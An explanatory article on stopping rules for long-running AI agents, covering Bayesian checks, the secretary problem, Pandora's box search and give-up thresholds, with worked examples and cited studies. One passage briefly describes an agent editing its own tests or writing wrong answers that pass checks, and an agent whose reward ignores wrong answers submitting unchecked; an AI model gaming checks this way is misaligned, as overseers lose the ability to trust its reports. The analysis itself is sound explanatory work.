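# Stopping rules for long-running autonomous agents: when to stop, keep trying or escalate

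## What does a stopping rule decide?

A stopping rule is a rule for deciding whether to stop or continue, using only what has been observed so far. Optimal stopping, the branch of probability theory that looks for the best such rule, began with Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests in the 1940s. Statisticians and economists have since applied it to selling a house, looking for a job, proofreading a manuscript and monitoring a patient's pulse for a sudden change. It also applies to autonomous agents, which are systems, usually built on a language model, that take a sequence of actions towards a goal. A run is one continuous attempt by an agent at a task. After each step of a run, which may last hours or days, the agent can deliver what it has, continue, give up, or escalate, which means handing the task or the decision to a person or a stronger model.

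In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic had dozens of agents, all running on its Claude models, write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and the team moved the work to a new platform. The successful run took eleven days and about six billion output tokens. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents sometimes badly misjudged how much work remained. On the morning of day 5 they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Another lemma was expected to take days until an agent noticed that it depended on a result expected to take months. On day 10 an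 agent gave up on one hard statement rather than spend a night on it, and replaced it with an easier version. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, so escalation to a human played almost no part. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent reported this but cautioned that the platform had checked each statement separately and that the whole proof still had to be rechecked.

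### Stopping, and what to do on stopping

Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations, whose joint probabilities the decision-maker knows, and a reward for stopping after each one. A stopping rule determines when to stop, and its decision to stop after n observations may depend only on those n observations. "Stop after three failed tests in a row" is therefore a stopping rule, but "stop when the test score is at its highest point of the whole run" is not, because nobody can recognise that point until the run is over.

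An agent can keep going, deliver its work, give up or escalate. The last three all end the run, so a stopping rule decides between continuing and stopping. The agent can identify the best way to end the run on present evidence, use the value of that ending as the reward for stopping, and compare it with the value of continuing.

Deciding when to stop is also separate from choosing the next step. *HESP* (2026) tested language-model agents that triage alerts, and varied independently who selected the next probe and who could end the investigation. In one configuration, verified completion rose from 0 to 86% of 72 episodes once a controller outside the model could also end the run. This result is close to mechanical, because an agent that never stops completes nothing, however competently it gathers evidence. A simulation without a language model had already predicted about 90% completion when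 a controller could stop such an agent.

### Belief and evidence

To compare stopping with going on, the agent needs a belief: the probability it gives to a statement, such as "this answer is right", after the evidence so far. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

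new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the belief and a ratio below 1 lowers it. With several pieces of evidence, the agent multiplies the ratios, provided the pieces are independent once one knows whether the answer is right. Taking the logarithm of this formula turns the product into a running sum, which Shaikh (2026) uses in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* to model an agent that decides partway through its reasoning whether to hand over to a stronger model. Shaikh calls the independence condition an idealisation because the signals a model emits from one token to the next are correlated.

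Suppose an agent has finished an answer and believes it is 70% likely to be right. Submitting adds 10 points if the answer is right and subtracts 20 if it is wrong. Running a check subtracts 1 point, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Escalating subtracts 5 points and produces a right answer 95% of the time.

Submitting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Escalating at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 5 = 3.5. If those were the only options, the agent should escalate.

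Now let it run the check first. The old odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which lifts the odds to 10.5 and the belief to 0.91. A fail has a ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which drops the belief to 0.23. After a pass, submitting is worth 7.4 and beats escalating. After a fail, submitting would lose 13.2 on average, so the agent escalates for 3.5. A pass has probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the whole plan is worth

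−1 + 0.69 × 7.39 + 0.31 × 3.5 ≈ 5.2

The plan beats the best immediate choice by 1.7, which is the value of waiting, the gain from being able to decide later with more evidence. The agent should run this check if doing so reduces the plan's value by no more than about 2.7, and escalate at once if the reduction would be larger.

The check has value because the agent can act differently depending on the result. On average, the check leaves the belief unchanged, since 0.69 × 0.91 + 0.31 × 0.23 is still 0.7. Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. Shaikh compares the belief with a share price, which can be a martingale while an option to buy the share still has value. An agent that planned to submit regardless of the result would lose 1 by running the check and gain nothing, and its plan would be worth 0.

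### Why past costs drop out

Suppose the agent had already spent 40 before it reached this point. Counting that expense lowers the value of submitting from 1 to −39, of escalating from 3.5 to −36.5 and of checking first from 5.2 to −34.8. Checking first is still best by the same margin. A sunk cost, which is money or time that no choice can recover, lowers the value of every option equally, so it cannot change their order. Shaikh's model counts the steps still to come and the chance of a wrong answer at the end against continuing, but leaves out the steps already taken.

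The history of a run can matter in other ways. Ten failed attempts are evidence that the eleventh will fail, so the agent's estimate of its chance of success should account for them. Money spent from a capped budget leaves less for the rest of the run. Earlier work may also reduce the work that remains. About 7% of the final Fermat proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed early attempts.

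People often let sunk costs influence whether they continue a project. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might do the same, but experiments disagree. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B business vignettes that varied whether a project had already received investment. A past investment raises the rate at which people continue by about 35 percentage points, but Bose found no such effect in the model, for either textbook or invented projects. *CogBias* (2026) cites an earlier study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs.

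Context may explain part of the disagreement. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) put OpenAI's o4-mini through a classic investment task in 6,500 trials. In one version, the model decided alone how to divide $20 million between two divisions. It gave an average of $4.65 million to a division that had done badly since the model chose it earlier, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the earlier choice. People tend to do the reverse, investing more when the failed choice was their own. But when two copies of the model deliberated as equals, they increased their commitment to the failing division in 99.2% of trials, against 46.2% when one copy merely advised the other. In a further test, the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. This is weak evidence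 of a sunk-cost effect, because the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division, which is a selfish reason to fund it regardless of past spending. The experiments all used written business scenarios, so they don't show how an agent treats hours of its own work. The result for deliberating peers is still a reason for caution in systems where several agents jointly decide whether to go on.

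### Working backwards

The worked example allowed one check. With more, the value of a check depends on what the agent would do after it, including whether it would check again. Backward induction resolves the circularity by starting at the end. When no checks remain, the agent takes the best ending, and its value is easy to compute for every possible belief. One stage earlier, the agent compares the best ending now with the cost of a check plus the average of the values just computed. It repeats this, stage by stage, back to the present. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts the procedure in one line:

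Vₙ(b) = max{ S(b), −c + E[Vₙ₊₁(b′)] }

Here Vₙ(b) is the value of being at stage n with belief b, S(b) is the value of the best ending at that belief, c is the cost of one more step, and b′ is the belief after that step. E is the average over what the step might reveal.

The table shows one round of this for the beliefs the example can reach, assuming a further check is as good as the first and errs independently of it.

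| Situation | Belief | Submit | Escalate | One more check, then the best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 5.19 |
| After a pass | 0.91 | 7.39 | 3.50 | 7.43 |
| After a fail | 0.23 | −13.23 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| After a pass and a fail | 0.57 | −2.97 | 3.50 | 3.79 |

After one pass, a second check is worth only 0.04 more than submitting. Allowing it raises the value of the whole plan from 5.19 to 5.21, and with no limit on checks the value is about 5.3. Most of the gain comes from the first check. If the second check repeats the same test on the same answer, and the test is deterministic, it adds no information and subtracts 1 from the payoff.

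The calculation in this example stays small because a single number, the belief, summarizes the whole history. Without such a summary, the agent would need a separate value for every possible sequence of observations. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the same textbook, Ferguson notes that a problem with twenty observations, each with ten possible values, is already too large to solve this way.

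### Looking one step ahead

The one-step look-ahead rule takes less computation. It stops as soon as stopping now is worth at least as much as taking one more step and then stopping, and it ignores everything beyond that step. Ferguson gives an example in which the rule fails, where the rewards for stopping at successive stages are 1, 0, 2 and then 0 forever. The rule stops immediately with 1, since the next reward is lower, and never reaches the 2. A programming agent faces the same problem when it must break working code before it can improve it.

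A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop an agent too early but not too late. The notes *Optimal stopping* split the gain from continuing into the gain from the next step and the gain from later steps. The gain from later steps is never negative, because the agent can stop after the next step if it sees no further gain. Continuing is therefore right whenever the next step brings a net gain. When it doesn't, stopping may be premature, because later steps could still make continuing worthwhile.

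Stopping when the one-step rule favours it is also right in a class of problems called the monotone case, which the mathematicians Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins identified in 1961. In these problems, once the rule favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observes. With a fixed last stage, the proof again uses backward induction. At the second-to-last stage, stopping is at least as good as going on, so the value there is the reward for stopping. The same comparison then settles each earlier stage, back to the present. Without a last stage, the result needs further conditions. For example, if stopping at stage n gives a reward of 1/(n + 1) and never stopping gives a reward of 2, an agent following the rule stops at the start and receives 1 instead of 2. An agent with a fixed budget has a last stage, so this problem does not arise.

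Proofreading and searching a program for bugs are both monotone under simple conditions. Suppose the number of bugs in a program follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20, and each review finds each remaining bug with probability one half. The agent loses one point for each review and one for each bug left in. On average, the first review should find 10 bugs, the next 5, then 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6. The fifth would lose more points than it saves, and later reviews would save even less, so the agent should stop after four. Under these assumptions, the number of bugs already found doesn't affect the decision, because it carries no information about how many are left.

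The example of the uncertain answer is not monotone. After a failed check, the agent escalates under the one-step rule. But if it checked again and got a pass, its belief would rise to 0.57, where one more check beats escalation by 0.29 (see the table). Escalating after the first fail is still the best choice here, but showing that requires the longer calculation. Problems are often not monotone when evidence can move a belief back and forth, as it usually can in a long run.

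### What the calculation takes for granted

The figure of 5.2 depends on the agent knowing the odds. Suppose it believes an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, but only half of such answers are. Checking the answer, then submitting on a pass and escalating on a fail, is then worth 3.1, less than escalating at once. Such errors are common in practice. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) showed that language models misjudge their own accuracy, and that a smaller and a larger model of the same family can err in opposite directions.

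It also depends on wrong answers usually failing the check, which is what makes a pass informative. If the agent can edit the tests, or has learned to write wrong answers that look right, wrong answers may pass as often as right ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1, and if the overseer still trusts the check, the plan is worth 0.25.

Finally, whoever decides when to stop must share the overseer's goal. If the agent is rewarded for right answers but not penalized for wrong ones, submitting unchecked is worth 7 to it and checking first only 6.7, so it submits unchecked. The overseer, who bears the loss from wrong answers, then gets 1 instead of 5.2. The problem remains even when the odds are known and the signals are honest. Ferguson describes a game in which a player tosses a fair coin, stops at any time, and receives the proportion of heads so far. In 1965 Chow and Robbins found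 a stopping rule with an expected proportion above 0.79. Anyone who took the final proportion as an estimate of the coin's bias would be badly misled, even though the coin is fair and the player reports every toss.

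## When should an agent take the best option it has found?

The uncertain-answer example involved a single answer that was either right or wrong. An agent can often produce many answers of varying quality, such as drafts of a report or designs for a program, and must then decide when the best one so far is good enough. The classic version is the secretary problem, which Martin Gardner presented in *Scientific American* in February 1960 as a game with slips of paper. In the usual telling, an employer interviews applicants for one post and must accept or reject each one before seeing the next.

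### The secretary problem

The problem rests on five assumptions. The employer knows the number of applicants, n. Every order of arrival is equally likely. The employer learns only how each applicant ranks against the earlier ones. A rejected applicant cannot come back. Only the best applicant counts, so hiring the second best is worth no more than hiring the worst.

Under these assumptions the employer should consider only records, meaning applicants who are better than everyone before them. A record at position j is the best of all with probability j/n, because that is the chance that the best applicant is among the first j. This probability rises with each interview, while the chance of getting the best applicant by waiting never rises, because the employer can always ignore the next applicant. At some point accepting a record becomes better than waiting, and it stays better. The best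 strategy is therefore a cutoff rule, in which the employer passes over the first s applicants and then takes the next record.

To find the best cutoff, suppose the best applicant is at some position j after the cutoff, which has probability 1/n for each j. The employer hires this person only if nobody between the cutoff and position j was a record. That happens when the best of the first j − 1 applicants was among the first s, which has probability s/(j − 1). Adding up over all positions after the cutoff, as Ferguson does in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, gives the probability of winning:

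P(s) = (s/n) × [1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

With ten applicants and a cutoff of 3, the bracket is 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9 = 1.329, and the employer wins with probability 0.3 × 1.329, or 39.9%. A cutoff of 2 gives 36.6% and a cutoff of 4 gives 39.8%, so a cutoff of 3 is best, but only slightly better than 4.

For large n, let x = s/n be the share of applicants to pass over. The bracket approaches −ln x, so the win probability approaches −x ln x. Its slope is −ln x − 1, which is zero when x = 1/e, or about 0.368, and the win probability there is also 1/e. The employer should pass over the first 37% of applicants and will hire the best one 37% of the time, whether there are a hundred applicants or a million. The exact cutoff matters little, since passing over either a quarter or half of the applicants still wins about 35% of the time.

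When the rule misses the best applicant, it often picks a much worse one. In 37% of searches, the best applicant is among those passed over, so no later applicant can beat all the earlier ones and the employer has to take whoever comes last.

### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the employer sees each applicant's score and knows that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two applicants, taking the first if the score is above 0.5 and otherwise waiting for the second wins 75% of the time, compared with 50% using ranks alone. In longer searches, the employer accepts the best applicant so far only if the score clears a threshold. The threshold falls as fewer applicants remain, and is 0.69 with two still to come and 0.5 with one. This rule wins about 61% of the time with ten applicants, and the rate approaches 58% as the number grows. The advantage depends on knowing the range of scores.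 If the employer knows only that scores are spread evenly between two unknown limits, no rule can guarantee a better result than ranks alone.

A searcher who repeats the same kind of search can learn the distribution of values. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017), people repeatedly played a game in which they opened boxes with values inside. Taken together, their stopping decisions stayed close to the thresholds that are optimal for a known distribution, although a simulated learner approached those thresholds faster and made fewer large errors in its first game. The players did better than is typical. Scientific American's *This Elegant Math Problem Helps You Find the Best Choice* reports that studies usually find that people stop searching too early.

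Random order is also a doubtful assumption for an agent, whose later drafts may be better because it has learned from the earlier ones or switched to a stronger model. The mathematician F. Thomas Bruss published a rule in 2000 that covers such cases, provided the agent knows the probability p that each draft will be a record (the best so far) and these events are independent. When the agent finds a record, it adds up the odds of a record, p/(1 − p), for all the drafts still to come. It accepts the current record if the sum is at most 1 and otherwise waits for the next one. The sum equals the probability of exactly one more record divided by the probability of none, so when it is below 1, the current record is more likely to be the last than to be followed by exactly one more.

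In the secretary problem, the kth applicant is a record with probability 1/k, so the odds of a record are 1/(k − 1). With ten applicants, the odds after the fourth add up to 0.996 and the odds after the third to 1.329, so the employer starts accepting at the fourth, as before. If an agent instead writes five drafts with a weak model and then five with a stronger one, and each strong draft is as good as the better of two weak ones, the odds for the last five drafts are 2/5, 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and 2/13, which add up to 1.24. The agent should therefore pass over all five weak drafts and take the first record after them, which wins 41% of the time. Bruss's rule wins with probability at least 1/e whenever the odds for the whole sequence add up to at least 1.

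An unknown number of options is a bigger problem. If n is random, the highest achievable probability of choosing the best option can be close to zero for some distributions of n, even when the agent knows the distribution. In 1984, Bruss avoided this problem with a rule based on time instead of counting. The rule assumes that each option arrives at a random moment before a deadline, independently of the others, and that the agent knows how likely each moment is. The agent watches until the time by which any given option has a 1/e chance of having arrived, then takes the first option better than all earlier ones. This chooses the best option with probability at least 1/e, however many options there are, but ends with nothing in 37% of searches. With a ten-hour deadline and all moments equally likely, the agent would watch for about 3.7 hours.

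For most work, the assumption that only the very best option counts is the least realistic of the five. Suppose instead that the payoff is the quality of the chosen option, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the searcher still sees only ranks. The average payoff of a cutoff rule is then

1 − 1/(2(s + 1)) − s/(2n)

A searcher who passes over too few options at the start risks accepting one that has beaten only a few others, while one who passes over too many risks having to take the last option. With a hundred options, passing over the first 37 yields an average value of 0.80, while passing over only the first 9 yields 0.905. The cutoff with the highest average value is roughly the square root of the number of options, so the 37% rule makes a searcher who cares about quality wait far too long.

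If the searcher also sees the values and knows their distribution, backward induction gives the best stopping rule. The notes *Optimal stopping* call this the Cayley–Moser problem. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the last option is worth 0.5 on average, so the searcher should accept the second-to-last if it is above 0.5. With two options left, this rule gives an average payoff of 0.625, which becomes the threshold for the option before them, and so on back to the start. With ten options, the first threshold is 0.85 and the average payoff is 0.86.

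### When the agent keeps its drafts

All these rules assume that the searcher cannot go back to an option it has passed up. Some of an agent's choices do work that way, such as whether to accept an offer of cheap computing time that expires within minutes. But an agent normally saves its drafts and code, so it can return to an earlier version at any time. Its reason to stop is that each try takes money or time. Otherwise, it would make as many drafts as it could and deliver the best.

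Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem of search with costs, now known as Pandora's box. A searcher faces a number of closed boxes. Opening one costs a fee and reveals a value, and the searcher can stop at any point and keep the best value found. In the simplest case, all boxes have the same fee c and the same known distribution of values v. The searcher should stop when the best value so far exceeds the reservation value t, which solves

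E[max(v − t, 0)] = c

The left side is the expected gain from one more try when the searcher already holds t, and the right side is the cost of that try. The searcher only needs to look one step ahead because the problem is monotone. The best saved draft never gets worse, so once another try isn't worth making, no later try will be either.

Suppose an agent's drafts have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and making each one subtracts 0.02 from the final value. A new draft beats one worth t with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average when it does, so the expected gain from another draft is (1 − t)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives the reservation value, t = 0.8. One draft in five is above 0.8, so an agent that stops at the first such draft makes five on average. The draft it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, or 0.8 after subtracting 5 × 0.02. This equals t because, with unlimited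 tries, the reservation value is also the expected net value of the whole search. If each draft subtracted only 0.005, t would rise to 0.9 and the agent would make ten drafts on average.

An agent that fixed the number of drafts in advance would do best with six. The best of six is worth 0.857 on average, or 0.737 after costs. The stopping rule adds 0.063 to that because the agent makes fewer drafts when it gets a good one early and more when it doesn't.

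With unlimited tries, the agent always delivers the draft it has just written, so saved drafts matter only when it can run out of tries. With a limit of ten drafts, there is an 11% chance that none reaches 0.8, in which case the agent delivers the best of the ten. The threshold is still 0.8, and the net value falls only to 0.79.

The table compares the best rules for ten options with values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

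| What the searcher knows and wants | Best rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No going back, ranks only, only the best counts | Pass over 3, then take the next record | Finds the best 39.9% of the time |
| No going back, known distribution, only the best counts | Take a record above a falling threshold | Finds the best about 61% of the time |
| No going back, ranks only, quality counts | Pass over 2, then take the next record | Average value 0.73 |
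| No going back, known distribution, quality counts | Take a value above a threshold that falls from 0.85 to 0.5 | Average value 0.86 |
| Saved drafts, free tries | Make all ten and take the best | Average value 0.91 |
| Saved drafts, 0.02 per try | Stop at the first value above 0.8 | Average value 0.79 after costs |

Some finds lose value while the search goes on. A patch for a program may stop working as other people change the code. *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) studies a general version of the search problem in which fees, values and saved finds can all change with time. Computing the best plan is NP-hard in this version, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. If only the saved finds lose value, a fast method still gets at least 73% of the best possible result.

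### When the options differ

Weitzman's result also covers boxes with different fees and distributions. The searcher computes a reservation value for each box, opens the boxes in descending order of that value, and stops when the best value found so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

This order can be surprising. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) repeats an example of Weitzman's in which one box has a higher average value, a lower fee, a higher minimum and a lower variance than another, yet the searcher should open it second. The same can happen in a programming task. Suppose a quick patch costs 0.05 and is worth 0.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, while a full rewrite costs 0.10 and is worth 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. The reservation value is 0.5 for the patch and 0.67 for the rewrite, so the agent should try the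 rewrite first. If it started with the patch, it would go on to try the rewrite whatever the patch was worth. If it starts with the rewrite, it needs the patch only when the rewrite fails, which saves 0.05 in 30% of cases. The expected value after costs is 0.55 if the agent starts with the rewrite and 0.535 if it starts with the patch.

Amanatidis and colleagues reproduce a short proof by Kleinberg and others that one number per box, t, is enough. In the proof, an imaginary investor pays every fee and in return keeps any part of the chosen value above that box's t. By the definition of t, the investor breaks even on average if the searcher always takes a value that exceeds its box's t, and loses money otherwise. The deal therefore never makes the searcher worse off on average. Under the deal, the searcher can get at most the highest of all the values, each capped at its own t. Weitzman's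 rule always secures that amount and never passes up a value above t, so the investor breaks even and no other strategy can do better. The proof requires the boxes to be independent, a condition that fails when one failed approach shows an agent that similar ones will also fail.

*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the reservation value, a version of the Gittins index from bandit theory, to choose costly experiments such as training runs with different settings. The method updates the values after each result to allow for correlations, so the proof of optimality no longer applies. A common alternative ranks experiments by expected gain divided by cost. Xie and colleagues point out that if every experiment costs the same, this ratio leads to the same choices whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000. The ratio therefore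 doesn't help decide when to stop.

An agent can also deliver a draft without testing it, but Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking it. Allowing unopened boxes makes the problem NP-hard too. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation that holds one box in reserve and searches the others. Each box is a language model that could answer a given prompt, and opening it means using compute to get a better estimate of how well that model would do. On mathematical problems, for instance, the better estimate comes from reading the first 20 tokens of the model's reasoning.

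Fisch and colleagues measured loss as the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight plus the cost of the estimates, averaged over a range of prices. On the mathematical problems, the loss was 0.105 with reservation values, 0.117 when the system never bought an estimate and 0.128 when it always did. On factual questions, where some models could look up documents, the corresponding losses were 0.118, 0.150 and 0.141. A simple heuristic, which bought estimates for models that already looked close to the best, had a loss of 0.105 on the mathematical problems and 0.128 on the factual questions, but it was given the number of estimates to buy from the reservation-value method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing how many estimates to buy, and a smaller part from knowing which ones.

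### Learning the threshold while searching

The reservation value depends on the distribution of values, which an agent facing a new task doesn't know. It can learn the distribution from its own drafts, but then each draft both gives it another option and changes its estimate of the distribution.

The threshold rule can fail when an agent learns about its options as it searches. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two kinds of task it has. In one, every draft is worth 0.6. In the other, which has a hidden trick, drafts are worth 0.7 or 1 with equal probability. Each try subtracts 0.05 from the total value. An agent that finds a 0.6 should stop, since every further draft would be the same. An agent that finds a 0.7 should continue, because the next try has an even chance of adding 0.3. No single threshold would make it accept a 0.6 but reject a 0.7. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While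 Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation values are still optimal for a large class of learning rules.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies the idea to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a model's output, the model writes a fixed number N of responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The reward model is a verifier trained to predict which responses people would prefer. Kalayci and colleagues treat each response as a box with an unknown distribution of scores. Their algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the threshold t, a figure that t is unlikely to exceed given the scores so far, and stops when the best response scores above that bound. The bound starts high and tightens as scores come in. Starting high makes sense because an agent that sets t too high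 wastes a few tries, while one that sets it too low stops and never discovers the mistake.

Reward models score some prompts much higher than others, so the practical version puts scores on a common scale. After a minimum number of responses, it fits a curve to the scores above the median and estimates the score that only the top 1% of responses would reach. It then converts each score into an acceptance rate, an estimate of how likely a user would be to accept the response. The rate is 1 for a response at or above the top-1% mark and falls towards 0 below it. The algorithm computes t on this scale.

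Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations, they generated 960 responses and replayed them in 100 random orders. The adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N sampling to reach the same average acceptance rate, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. In this variant, the user sets the target acceptance rate directly, so the algorithm learns what a top response looks like but doesn't weigh the cost of another try. They separately compared the version that does weigh cost with best-of-N, using the same average number of responses. Its best response won more than 54% of comparisons at most of the cost levels tested, counting ties as half a win.

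The reward in these experiments is a reward model's score, not a human judgement or a check that the answer is correct. The savings therefore apply to finding high-scoring responses. An agent that searches for high scores also finds responses that the reward model overrates, so a high score can be misleading.

The theoretical guarantee is loose. If scores follow an exponential distribution and the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss compared with a searcher who knows the distribution is at most the average score of one response, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the average score is 1 and each response subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, the informed searcher's net payoff is only about 3.

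*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reward model's scores to decide when to stop, but measures accuracy on competition mathematics. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed with unknown mean and variance. It starts with three responses, updates its estimates after each new one, and continues for longer when the scores vary widely or the best is not far above the average. The table compares it with best-of-32 sampling using the same reward model.

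| Model | Responses, adaptive | Accuracy, adaptive | Accuracy, fixed 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 15.8 | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 5.0 | 94.8% | 95.5% |

The method cut the number of responses by between half and five sixths and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Choosing a fixed number of responses smaller than 32 might also achieve some of this reduction.

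### Can a language model follow the rule itself?

In these systems a separate program decides when to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model can decide this itself. Its version of Pandora's box had three boxes, one of which held a prize. At each step the model could check a box, which reduced the final reward by a known factor, or commit to one. The paper compared the moves of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in 100 such games with those of a policy that it treats as optimal.

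When the prompt gave the probability that each box held the prize and the model could reason before acting, it followed the policy in 94% of games. Its average reward was 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the policy. Without the probabilities, it followed the policy in only 23% of games, mostly because the policy depends on numbers the model never saw. A model that had the probabilities but couldn't reason first followed the policy in only 20% of games. The model could evidently work out the policy, but it needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason before acting.

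Real tasks seldom come with such numbers. Ding and colleagues also had the model write code to read data files of unknown format, where it could test its assumptions first or run the code straight away. Reinforcement learning with a reward that included penalties for testing and running code raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. But the trained model still tested something before first running its code in every case, even when the penalty for running code was relatively small. When a separate small predictor supplied probabilities for the likely formats during training and use, the model adapted its behaviour to the penalties, but the average reward rose only a little further, to 0.268.

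## How long should an agent keep trying a task that may be impossible?

In the search problems, the agent always had a draft of some value to deliver. Other tasks, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, yield nothing until the agent succeeds. If the agent doesn't know whether such a task is possible, each hour without success makes success look less likely, and at some point the agent should give up.

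### The give-up threshold

Economists treat this choice as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker divides tries among options (called "arms", after the levers of slot machines) and learns an arm's rewards only by trying it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a version with one safe arm, which gives a known reward, and one risky arm, which is either good or bad. A good arm gives rewards at random times at a constant average rate, and a bad arm never gives any. Economists call this a "good news" bandit because one reward from the risky arm proves that it is good, while a period without rewards only lowers the estimated probability that it is.

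Suppose an agent gives a task a 0.6 chance of being solvable. If it is solvable, each hour of work succeeds with probability 0.2. An hour subtracts 1 point and a solution adds 20. At belief b, the next hour brings in 0.2 × 20 × b on average, so it is worth working as long as

b > 1/(0.2 × 20) = 0.25

An hour's work fails 80% of the time on a solvable task and always on an impossible one, so a failed hour has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The odds that the task is solvable start at 1.5 and shrink by a fifth with each failed hour. After six failed hours, the probability that the task is solvable is 0.28, and the agent continues. After the seventh, the probability is 0.24, and the agent gives up.

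The problem is monotone, because success ends the run and failure only lowers the belief, so the one-step rule is exact.

Giving up after seven hours is worth 4.31 points at the start, compared with 4.24 for six hours and 4.29 for eight, so being off by an hour makes little difference. The agent still abandons a solvable task 21% of the time (0.8 to the seventh power). Stopping is still the right choice, because only 24% of the tasks it abandons are solvable, and continuing to work on all of them would lose more points than it gained. Raising the prize from 20 to 200 would extend the limit only from seven hours to 19, and the agent would then abandon 1.4% of solvable tasks.

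The risky arm of Keller and colleagues differs from a single task in that a good arm keeps paying, which makes it more valuable to find out whether it is good. An agent faces this situation when it tries out a new method for a recurring job. They showed that a lone decision-maker should return to the safe arm when the belief falls to

μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

where s is the safe arm's hourly payoff, g is a good arm's average hourly payoff, and μ is the hourly discount rate divided by the success rate. Suppose the old method earns 1 an hour, a good new method earns 20 at an average rate of 0.2 times an hour, and a payoff loses 5% of its value for each hour of delay. An agent that looked only at immediate payoffs would drop the new method at a belief of 0.25, as before. The best cutoff is 0.0625, so from a belief of 0.6 the agent should accept about 15.6 hours without a success instead of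 7.5.

If several agents share their results but each spends its own time, each has an incentive to leave the experimenting to the others. When they all follow the same equilibrium strategy, they stop at the lone agent's cutoff. Four agents that maximised their joint payoff would continue until the belief fell to 0.019.

### When the success rate is unknown or changes

An agent seldom knows how fast it would solve a task. Suppose half of the solvable tasks are easy, with a 0.35 chance of success each hour, and half are hard, with a 0.05 chance. The average is still 0.2, but the agent should now give up after four failed hours instead of seven, because each failure makes it more likely both that the task is impossible and that, if solvable, it is hard. Under this rule, the agent abandons 18% of the easy tasks and 81% of the hard ones. It loses little by abandoning the hard tasks, because even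 an agent that could recognise them would only break even by working on them.

The success rate may also fall during a run, for example because the agent tries its most promising ideas first. The one-step rule is still exact, but the agent stops earlier. If the hourly success rate starts at 0.2 and falls by a tenth of its current value each hour, the agent should give up after five failures, even though it still gives the task a 0.38 chance of being solvable.

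The one-step rule fails when the success rate rises over time. Suppose the agent must spend three hours reading code before it has any chance of success, and after that the chance is 0.2 an hour. The rule would have it stop immediately, since the next hour can't succeed. But after the reading, continuing would be worth 4.31, so starting is worth 1.31. The agent should read for three hours, during which a lack of success isn't evidence that the task is impossible, and then allow itself seven failures. If the reading took five hours, it shouldn't start.

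### Starting again

The agent can also abandon its current run and start the task afresh. A restart changes only the run, so it doesn't help the agent in the first example, whose chance of success in the next hour is the same in a new run as in an old one.

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give the exact condition for restarting when the remaining budget is fixed. If restarting is free and attempts at the same task are independent, the agent should restart when a fresh run is more likely than the current one to succeed within that budget. A success rate that falls during a run favours restarting, while a rising one can favour continuing. An agent that knows only that it hasn't succeeded yet can't tell which case it is in, because the run may be about to finish or may have failed in its first minutes.

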